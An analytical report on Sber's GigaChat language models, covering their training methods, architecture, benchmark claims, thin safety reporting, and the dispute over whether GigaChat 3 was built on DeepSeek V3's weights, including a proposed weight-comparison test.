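After a model has learned from example answers, developers often train it on pairs of answers to the same request, one better and one worse. Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, does this by comparing the model with a frozen copy of itself. For an answer $y$ to a request $x$, let

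$$r(y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

so that $r$ is positive if training has made the answer more probable than it was in the frozen copy. Ordinary DPO widens the gap between $r$ for the better answer, $y_w$, and $r$ for the worse one, $y_l$. The trouble is that the gap can widen while both answers become less probable, as long as the worse one falls faster. The GigaChat team blamed this for instability and invented facts, and changed the loss to

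$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta_w\, r(y_w) - \beta_l\, r(y_l)\big) - r(y_w)$$

Here σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The separate weights $\beta_w$ and $\beta_l$ let the developers put more emphasis on improving good answers than on suppressing bad ones, and the last term directly rewards the model for making the good answer more probable. The published equation has a plus sign before that term, which would penalize this instead. The team describes the term as a negative log-likelihood, so the plus must be a misprint.

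The version with DPO scored about the same overall as the version without it on MERA, the Russian benchmark on which ruGPT-3.5 had done so badly, with a total of 51.1 compared with 51.2. Scores rose from 38.5% to 44.1% on one set of programming tasks but fell from 46.2% to 39.3% on a set of hard maths problems.

The team compared GigaChat-A3B with open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters that were 9 to 11 months old. It did better on Russian facts, scoring 68.8% on a question set where Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 scored 37.3%. On following precise instructions, it scored 43.3% and Qwen scored 81.9%. In his newsletter Import AI (2025), Jack Clark predicted trouble in the "commoditized small open-weight model arena", and these scores support his prediction for users who don't need Russian.

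### GigaChat 3 and the cost of memory

In November 2025 Sber published GigaChat 3 Ultra Preview, which has 702 billion parameters, 36 billion of them active, and a smaller model, Lightning, which has 10 billion parameters, 1.8 billion of them active. It released both under the MIT licence. In the repository description, salute-developers' *GigaChat 3 Ultra & Lightning*, the team wrote that DeepSeek V3, a Chinese open model, had inspired Ultra's design but that they had trained Ultra from scratch. Critics disputed that Ultra was trained from scratch.

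Two features of the design make a large model more efficient to run. While generating an answer, a model stores two vectors, a key and a value, for every earlier token in every layer so it doesn't have to recompute them. This KV cache grows with the length of the text and can fill a chip's memory. Multi-head latent attention (MLA) instead stores one much shorter vector per token and recovers the keys and values from it when needed.

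The second feature is multi-token prediction. A small extra part of the network predicts one token further ahead, and the main network checks the prediction on its next pass. A correct prediction yields two tokens in roughly the time of one. The team put the gain at about 40%, which matches their timings. Handling one request at a time, the base version of Lightning produced 334 tokens a second with the feature and 234 without it.

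Sber was too generous in writing that Lightning reached the level of Qwen3-4B. In Sber's own table, the current version of Qwen3-4B scores higher on seven of the ten tests. Lightning scores higher on general knowledge in Russian and English and on Russian facts.

GigaChat 3.5 Ultra, from July 2026, is smaller, with 432 billion parameters and 28 billion active. An outside developer who compressed it for cheaper hardware, in *GigaChat3.5 432B A28B NVFP4*, counted 256 routed experts, of which each token uses eight. Some layers still use MLA, and the rest use a form of linear attention called Gated DeltaNet, which has no growing cache at all. Each such layer keeps a table of fixed size, $S$, and rewrites it at every token $t$:

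$$S_t = \alpha_t\, S_{t-1}\,(I - \beta_t\, k_t k_t^\top) + \beta_t\, v_t k_t^\top$$

The bracketed term erases part of what the table held under the key $k_t$, and the last term writes the new value $v_t$ there. $\alpha_t$ sets how much of the old table is kept, and $\beta_t$ sets how strongly the new value replaces the old one. The computation per token does not grow with the length of the text, but a table of fixed size cannot hold everything, so the designers kept some full-attention layers.

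Sber reports that the cache takes about a quarter of the memory per token and that the model writes about 20% faster. A repost of the announcement, *GigaChat 3.5 Ultra Publicly Released*, adds that the same memory holds 2.14 times as much text. Given the smaller cache, one would expect nearly four times as much, and neither the announcement nor the model card explains the shortfall. Guessing ahead also speeds up the model, and a second prediction head raises that speed-up to as much as 2.2 times.

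The team also published the base model and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. Researchers can use the checkpoints to study when an ability appears, which they can't learn from the finished weights. Few laboratories have the hardware for such files, and an early count on ai-sage's download page, *GigaChat 3.5*, showed eight downloads of the checkpoints, compared with 552 for the main version.

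### Synthetic text and 8-bit training

The largest change in GigaChat 3's data was the increase in synthetic text to about 5.5 trillion tokens, roughly 600 times the unique synthetic text in GigaChat-A3B's training set. It includes questions and answers based on real texts, notes inserted into documents, and millions of maths and programming problems with solutions. The team did not state in the repository description whether the 5.5 trillion counts repeats, or which model wrote the text. They gave the same total in the March 2026 model card for *GigaChat 3.1 Ultra*, although they had added material since, so the figure is only a rough guide to 3.1's training data. For 3.5, as Mitchell reported, Sber instead stressed text written by people.

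GigaChat 3.1 is the same size as the preview. The main addition was a full DPO stage. The developers took the pairs of answers from the preview's output, so the model trained on mistakes it had actually made. They also ran the stage in FP8, a format that stores each number in 8 bits instead of the usual 16. Developers often train in 16 bits and round the weights to 8 afterwards, which lowers quality somewhat. The team wrote that training in FP8 from the start of the stage recovered that loss and sometimes beat the 16-bit version, while using much less memory. The model card does not give side-by-side scores for the two formats.

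Sber used FP8 in every stage of training GigaChat 3.5 and added online reinforcement learning, in which the model writes new answers during training and learns from their scores. Sber credits the reinforcement learning with the gains in following instructions and in arena tests, but the model card leaves out what produced the scores.

### First on MERA, last in the arena

Sber has promoted GigaChat's rank on MERA twice. In March 2025, it claimed that GigaChat 2 MAX ranked first, as reported in IANS's *Sber presents new neural network GigaChat 2.0*. Three months later, the team's paper listed the model's score as 67.0, behind Claude 3.7 Sonnet (68.2), DeepSeek V3 (67.7) and Gemini 1.5 Pro (67.5). In November, the team announced the GigaChat 3 preview as "top-1 on MERA" with a score of 68.3.

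The arena scores come from Sber's own tests, in which a judge chooses between two answers. The team published the preview's scores only in March 2026, alongside its successor's. Each arena figure below is the average of four tests.

| Model | Date | MERA | Arena, 3.1 model card | Arena against GPT-5, 3.5 model card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GigaChat MAX | October 2024 | 58.8 | – | – |
| GigaChat 2 MAX | March 2025 | 67.0 | 59.1 | – |
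| GigaChat 3 Ultra Preview | November 2025 | 68.3 | 43.6 | – |
| GigaChat 3.1 Ultra | March 2026 | 71.2 | 81.6 | 44.9 |
| GigaChat 3.5 Ultra | July 2026 | 67.3 | – | 68.7 |

The preview lost to its predecessor in all four arena tests, so people who upgraded for conversation got a worse chatbot. MERA was unlikely to show this, because the instructions listed in its *GigaChat-3.1-Ultra* (2026) require the model to answer without explanation, often with a single letter. Such a test measures knowledge, most of which comes from pretraining, while the arena tests measure how well answers are written, which the missing DPO stage would have improved.

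The same entry puts 3.1 in 22nd place, although it scored higher than the preview did when the preview ranked first. Ranks on the site change as more models are submitted, so the scores are safer to compare. The preview was also no better than GigaChat 2 MAX at code on MERA. The team listed the preview's score of 33.8 on the benchmark's programming section and left the space for GigaChat 2 MAX empty. MERA's *GigaChat 2 Max* (2025) gives the older model 34.6.

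The team compared GigaChat 3.1 with two models that were about a year old, DeepSeek's V3-0324 and Qwen3-235B. In a press release reposted by the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC, Sber claimed a win over the newer DeepSeek V3.1, which the model card doesn't include. The card's averages put GigaChat nearly three points ahead of V3-0324. On the 11 tests with listed scores for both models, GigaChat averages 66.6 and V3-0324 averages 64.8. Most of that 1.8-point lead comes from a single set of maths problems.

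In the March announcement, the team also says it found and fixed a "critical issue affecting evaluation quality". The announcement doesn't identify the issue or the scores it distorted, and the model card doesn't mention it, so readers can't tell whether it affected the preview's published results.

For GigaChat 3.5, the team turned to harder practical tests. SWE-bench Verified measures how many real bugs in open-source programs a model can fix, using the programs' own tests to check the fixes. GigaChat 3.5 scored 42.6%, up from 8.6% for 3.1, while DeepSeek V3.2, then seven months old, scored 44.8%. The gain over 3.1 is the most convincing improvement in the series, because a fix counts only if it passes the tests. On Terminal-Bench, where a model works through a command line, GigaChat 3.5 scored 13.5% and DeepSeek 29.2%. Sber compared the base version of GigaChat 3.5 with the newer DeepSeek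 V4 Flash, but not the finished version.

The MERA score, however, fell from 71.2 to 67.3, and the developers don't explain why in the card. Training for long answers and multi-step tasks may have made the model somewhat worse at one-word replies. Some of the reported gains also become losses when measured against earlier scores for 3.1. On MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam, the 3.5 card shows a rise from 73.6% to 75.7%, but the developers had reported 76.7% for 3.1 in March. On a set of 500 maths problems, the card shows a rise from 83% to 86%, but the earlier figure was 89.2%. Different test settings could explain the discrepancies, but that would mean results can't be compared between cards.

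The win rate of 68.7% against GPT-5, a model 11 months old, needs the most caution. The judge was another language model, MiniMax-M2.7. It gave DeepSeek V3.2 almost the same rate, 68.1%, so either both open models answer Russians better than GPT-5 does or the judge favours something in their style. The GigaChat team acknowledged in 2025 that they trained their open models to give "long and aesthetically pleasing" answers. A judge that favours such answers would score them higher even if their content were no better.

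### Computing time and safety

None of the model cards for GigaChat 3, 3.1 or 3.5 gives the training time or the number of chips, which the ruGPT and ruDALL-E developers had routinely listed. For GigaChat-A3B, the team reported only carbon dioxide emissions, 251 tonnes for the base model. They calculated this figure from the electricity used, the data centre's overhead and the emissions of the power supply, but published none of the three, so readers cannot use it to calculate GPU-days.

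The software directory SourceForge gives a second-hand figure of 14 trillion tokens for GigaChat 3 Ultra's training corpus. By the rule of thumb applied earlier to ruGPT-3.5, counting only active parameters, one pass through that corpus would take roughly 3 × 10²⁴ operations, about 240 to 320 times the likely total for ruGPT-3.5's main training. Nvidia H100 chips running at 40% of their top speed would need nearly 90,000 GPU-days.

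The team wrote little about safety. *GigaChat Family* lists it among the criteria paid annotators used to judge example dialogues. The paper says that the team's research should not contribute to censorship, and then that the online service includes "a censorship filter" against harmful content. It doesn't describe what the filter blocks or how often it is wrong. The filter is part of the service, so people who download the weights don't get it.

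They get a set of default instructions instead. According to the template in the 3.1 entry on MERA, GigaChat should answer safely and in line with current Russian law. Sber's message takes priority over anything from the user or an outside developer. That priority holds on Sber's servers, but anyone running a private copy can edit or delete the message.

A few of MERA's tests relate to safety. GigaChat 2 MAX scored 94.8% for harmlessness, the same as people, and GigaChat 3.1 scored 93.1%. These scores are consistent with a set of 58 questions, in which case the difference would be one question. On a test of recognising hate speech, 3.1 scored 87.9%. These tests measure whether a model can tell a harmful answer from a harmless one, so a model can pass them and still give harmful help when asked.

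The model cards for GigaChat 3.1 and 3.5 contain no safety results, such as refusal rates, tests of whether users can trick the model into breaking its rules, or tests of whether it could help with hacking or weapons. This matters more for GigaChat 3.5 than it did for ruGPT-3.5, because Sber trained the newer model to write code and use other programs, and published it along with the base weights, which have had no instruction training.

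## The dispute over whether GigaChat was built on DeepSeek's weights

In the repository description for GigaChat 3, salute-developers wrote that the team had trained the models "without relying on foreign base weights". Business Report (2025), a South African outlet, repeated the claim that Sber trained them from scratch. But some Habr readers accused the team of taking the finished weights of DeepSeek V3, the Chinese model whose design GigaChat 3 follows, and training them a little further.

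*A Study in Large-Scale AI Provenance Fraud and Its National Security Implications* (Duo:Uno, 2025) is the main written version of the accusation. Duo:Uno is a pseudonym for writers who say they are developing a television series about AI. They submitted the essay to LessWrong, a forum read by many AI researchers, but the moderators rejected it because it relied on text from a language model and fell short of their standard for new users. The essay's comparison of the two models' settings is still worth examining.

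### The accusation and the reply

Published models come with a configuration file, a list of settings that software reads before loading the weights. GigaChat 3's file gives the model type as "deepseek_v3". The model is also close in size to DeepSeek V3, and Duo:Uno argue that nobody arrives at so many similar settings independently. They also list Sber's known machines as about 1,000 V100s and 700 A100s, and write that training GigaChat 3 Ultra on them would take years. If Sber could not have trained the model, it must have got the weights elsewhere.

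Valentin Mamedov, who leads pretraining for GigaChat and is the first author of *GigaChat Family*, replied in the comments on Habr. Duo:Uno quotes the reply in English: "We took the architecture as a basis, but by no means the weights." Mamedov added that GigaChat differs from DeepSeek V3 in its parameter count and training process, and that the team does everything itself, from collecting data to training on a cluster. According to Duo:Uno, Mamedov did not answer questions about whether Sber had enough hardware.

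The team repeated the denial when it released GigaChat 3.1 in March 2026. The news brief *New Open-Weight Models Released* gives the announcement's source as r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum for people who run models on their own machines. AI-Radar's summary of the release says that the team used its own data and computers and that the model "is not a DeepSeek fine-tune".

So both sides agree that Sber copied the architecture. They disagree about the weights.

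### What the configuration file shows

The model type in a configuration file determines which code the software uses to build the network. The software then loads the network's weights from separate files. A team that trains a DeepSeek-style network from random weights has good reason to keep the DeepSeek label, because popular programs for running models already support it.

Sber had reused DeepSeek's code before. The file list for ai-sage's *GigaChat-20B-A3B-instruct*, a small model that Sber uploaded around December 2024, carries the tag "deepseek" and includes a file called "modelling_deepseek.py". The tag was public nearly a year before GigaChat 3. The uploader's username, vltnmmdv, is the one Duo:Uno give for Mamedov on Habr. Other developers also build on DeepSeek's work. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, based its Kimi K2 model on the DeepSeek V3 design and trained it from scratch.

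The table combines Duo:Uno's comparison with the numbers of experts. Those numbers come from EasyDeL, a software library that lists DeepSeek V3's dimensions, and from *GigaChat3-702B-A36B-preview*, a product page by the hosting company immers.cloud.

| Setting | DeepSeek V3 | GigaChat 3 Ultra Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 671 billion | 702 billion |
| Active parameters | 37 billion | 36 billion |
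| Layers | 61 | 64 |
| Attention heads per layer | 128 | 64 |
| Routed experts per layer | 256 | 256 |
| Position base | 10,000 | 100,000 |

Attention heads are parallel copies of the attention mechanism, each able to track a different relation between tokens. The position base is a constant in the formula that marks each token's position in the text, and a larger base suits longer texts. Sber also used a different tokenizer, which Duo:Uno believe Sber derived from Meta's Llama 3.

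### Would DeepSeek's weights fit?

The two networks differ in layers, heads and vocabulary, so nobody could load a complete DeepSeek checkpoint into GigaChat 3 unchanged. This gives Sber's position only limited support, because almost all the parameters are in the experts, which probably have the same dimensions in both models and so could be copied separately.

Each DeepSeek expert consists of three matrices, which convert between vectors of 7,168 numbers and vectors of 2,048, so it has 3 × 7,168 × 2,048, or about 44 million, parameters. A layer with experts has 256 routed experts and one shared expert, which together hold 11.3 billion parameters. DeepSeek V3 has 58 such layers, which follow three dense ones, so the experts hold 656 billion of its 671 billion parameters, or 98%.

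If GigaChat 3 has experts of the same size as DeepSeek's and also starts with three dense layers, its 61 expert layers would hold 690 billion parameters, leaving 12 billion for everything else. DeepSeek has about 15 billion outside its experts, and halving the number of heads should save a few billion. The reported 36 billion active parameters also fit if each token uses eight routed experts and the shared one, as in DeepSeek, because the experts would then contribute about 24 billion and the rest of the model 12 billion.

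The download page for ai-sage's *GigaChat3* lists 715 billion parameters, 13 billion more than Sber's headline figure. The extra parameters are probably for predicting a further token, which DeepSeek's design does with a full additional layer. In such a layer, experts of DeepSeek's size would account for 11.3 billion of the 13 billion.

Matching dimensions make copying possible but don't show that it happened. Kimi K2's experts have the same dimensions, and the model also has 64 attention heads. But Mamedov's point about the parameter count is weak, because someone could have copied DeepSeek's experts into 58 of GigaChat's layers and still ended up with a different total.

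Reusing the experts this way would have been odd, though, because experts learn to work with the vectors that the surrounding attention layers produce. With new attention layers and a new vocabulary, the model would write nonsense until it had gone through a great deal of further training. Anyone who wanted a cheap Russian version of DeepSeek would have kept the network intact and trained it on Russian text. Duo:Uno also call the added layers "nonsensical" from an engineering point of view, and conclude that Sber added them as a disguise. But a team that spent so much to hide the model's origin would surely also have removed DeepSeek's name from the configuration file. For a team training from scratch, 64 layers and 64 heads are ordinary design choices that need no retraining.

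### Could Sber have trained the model?

Sber hasn't given a clear token count for GigaChat 3. If it matched DeepSeek V3's 14.8 trillion, the rule of thumb used earlier gives this number of operations:

$$6 \times (36 \times 10^9) \times (14.8 \times 10^{12}) \approx 3.2 \times 10^{24}$$

An A100 can do at most 312 trillion operations a second in BF16, the 16-bit format commonly used for training. At 40% of that speed, 700 of them would need about 424 days, or 14 months, for the training. The estimate falls to 13 months with the 14 trillion tokens that SourceForge lists, and rises to at least 19 months with the "over 20 trillion" on the immers.cloud page. The V100s would hardly help, because they don't support BF16.

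"Years" is therefore an overstatement only if Sber used its chips efficiently. At 20% of the chips' top speed, the same run would take 28 months, and the team's figures for ruGPT-3 XL imply that its training ran at only about 9%.

The short time available is a bigger problem for Sber than the total compute. DeepSeek published V3 in late December 2024, and the GigaChat preview came out less than 11 months later. If the team started training only after V3's release, it needed around 900 A100s at 40% utilization for the whole period, or about 290 of the newer H100s, to train on 14.8 trillion tokens. The 700 A100s on Duo:Uno's list would have been slightly too few. But the preview may have been trained on fewer tokens, since Business Report described the model as still in training.

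The list is also probably incomplete. The V100s match Christofari, which dates from 2019. Duo:Uno note that A100s cannot compute natively in FP8, and take Sber's use of BF16 as a sign that it had no better chips. But the model card for *GigaChat 3.1 Ultra*, published four months after the preview, describes an entire stage of training in native FP8. By Duo:Uno's reasoning, Sber had newer chips by then. It is unknown when Sber got them or how many it got.

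MERA's leaderboard doesn't settle this. Its main entry for *GigaChat 3.1 Ultra* lists 32 H100s, but those were used for the benchmark run. An entry for the same model two days later, on MERA's programming tests, lists a single A100, which could hold less than an eighth of the model. The form evidently records whatever computer the testers were using.

### Answers about Russia as evidence

Duo:Uno also argue that a model trained on Russian data would defend Russia, and that answers critical of the Russian government therefore point to foreign weights.

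In a small test relevant to this dispute, a LessWrong user had Claude, Anthropic's model, write 21 questions on subjects that are politically sensitive in Russia. The user put them to GigaChat 3 in English and Russian and had Claude assess the answers. For comparison, the user gave the same questions to OpenAI's GPT-4o and a similar set about China to Alibaba's Qwen3.

| Model and subject | Slanted towards the government, in English | Slanted towards the government, in Russian or Chinese |
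|---|---|---|
| GigaChat 3, Russia | 0 | 3 |
| GPT-4o, Russia | 1 | 3 |
| Qwen3, China | 19 | 19 |
| GPT-4o, China | 4 | 9 |

GigaChat also refused two questions in English and three in Russian. With so few questions and a language model as the only judge, small differences mean nothing. The test does show that GigaChat leaned towards its own government far less than Qwen did. GigaChat also gave as many pro-Russian answers in Russian as GPT-4o did, but this doesn't show that it has GPT-4o's weights.

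A model's political answers can't identify its origin because too many things affect them. Developers everywhere train on much of the same public web, where the English text includes a lot of criticism of the Kremlin. Even GigaChat-A3B's web text was mostly English, so a model that Sber trained from scratch on such data could easily criticise Russia. Later training on example answers, or a few lines of default instructions, can also change a model's political answers without replacing its weights, so a modified DeepSeek could easily praise Russia.

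### GigaChat 2

Duo:Uno makes the same accusation against the March 2025 model GigaChat 2, calling it "common knowledge" that this model is a fine-tuned DeepSeek V3. The evidence for this claim is much weaker. Sber kept GigaChat 2 MAX closed, so outsiders can't read its configuration file or compare its weights with DeepSeek's, and the configuration file for GigaChat 3 describes a different model.

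The release dates are compatible with either account. GigaChat 2 came out less than three months after DeepSeek V3, which was too little time for Sber to train a model of that size from scratch but enough to fine-tune one. It was also enough time to finish a model Sber had started earlier, and the team could already build on GigaChat MAX, from October 2024. In June 2025 Jack Clark called the performance of the closed models "dubious" in Import AI, but that is a separate question from where their weights came from.

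The paid service charges by the token, so an outsider could still compare token counts. If GigaChat 2 MAX splits a long Russian text into the same number of tokens as the earlier GigaChat MAX, and a different number from DeepSeek, it is less likely to be a simple fine-tune of DeepSeek. This would not rule out the use of DeepSeek's weights, since developers can replace a tokenizer and retrain the parts of the network that depend on it.

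### Text from foreign models

A model trained from random initial weights can still get much of its factual knowledge and style, as well as some mistakes, from foreign models if they generated some of its training text. This doesn't involve copying their parameters, so Sber could have trained GigaChat 3 on such text and still truthfully said that it trained the model from scratch.

The repository description doesn't name the models that generated GigaChat 3's synthetic text, though salute-developers say they based the maths and programming tasks on PromptCoT, a published method for creating difficult problems. The card for *GigaChat 3.1 Ultra* doesn't name the models that rated the quality of the examples used in later training, either. Sber's denials cover only foreign weights, so it is still unclear whether GigaChat was trained on DeepSeek's answers.

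### Comparing the weights

The dispute over GigaChat 3's weights is easier to settle, because both sets are public. Take a matrix $A$ from one of DeepSeek's experts and a matrix $B$ of the same shape from GigaChat, and compute their cosine similarity:

$$\cos(A,B) = \frac{\sum_{ij} A_{ij}B_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{ij} A_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{ij} B_{ij}^2}}$$

The similarity is 1 for identical matrices and typically within about $1/\sqrt{n}$ of zero for unrelated ones, where $n$ is the number of entries. Each expert matrix has 14.7 million entries, so chance would produce a similarity of around 0.0003. Further training would make a copied expert less similar to the original, but it is very unlikely to bring the similarity down to that level. Even a similarity of 0.05 would be hard to explain without copying.

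The tester would have to compare each GigaChat layer with every DeepSeek layer, since the additional layers could be anywhere. Within each pair of layers, the tester would compare every expert in one with every expert in the other. Two control comparisons would show what scores to expect from related and unrelated models. DeepSeek's V3-0324 is a later version built on the same base model as V3, so their experts should be very similar. Kimi K2's experts have the right shape for the comparison but a separate origin, so they should score near zero.

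Someone could try to hide a copy by shuffling the 2,048 internal units of each expert, which doesn't change the expert's output if all three matrices are shuffled in the same way. The tester could still compare individual units. Each unit has a row of 7,168 numbers in the first matrix, and two unrelated rows have a similarity of about 0.01, so a copied row would stand out.

An ordinary computer can compare the weights one matrix at a time, even though one layer's experts take up about 23 GB in BF16. Duo:Uno list five methods of investigation in their essay but do not include comparing weights.

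The checkpoints from GigaChat 3.5 allow a different test, if Sber saved them from early enough in training. A network that starts from random weights predicts text hardly better than chance at first and then improves steeply, while one that starts from DeepSeek's weights would predict text well from the beginning. The early checkpoints' scores on a simple text-prediction test would therefore show how GigaChat 3.5 started. But GigaChat 3.5 differs from GigaChat 3 in architecture and size, so evidence that it was trained from scratch would not show that GigaChat 3 was too.

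Sber has continued to borrow from DeepSeek's published designs. GigaChat 4, which it released in November 2026, has 708 billion parameters and uses DeepSeek Sparse Attention to select the relevant parts of long texts (Antipov, 2026, *Сбер выпустил ИИ-монстра с 708 млрд параметров. Забрать его может любой*). Sber published the base model and intermediate checkpoints for this model too, so outsiders can run both tests on it.
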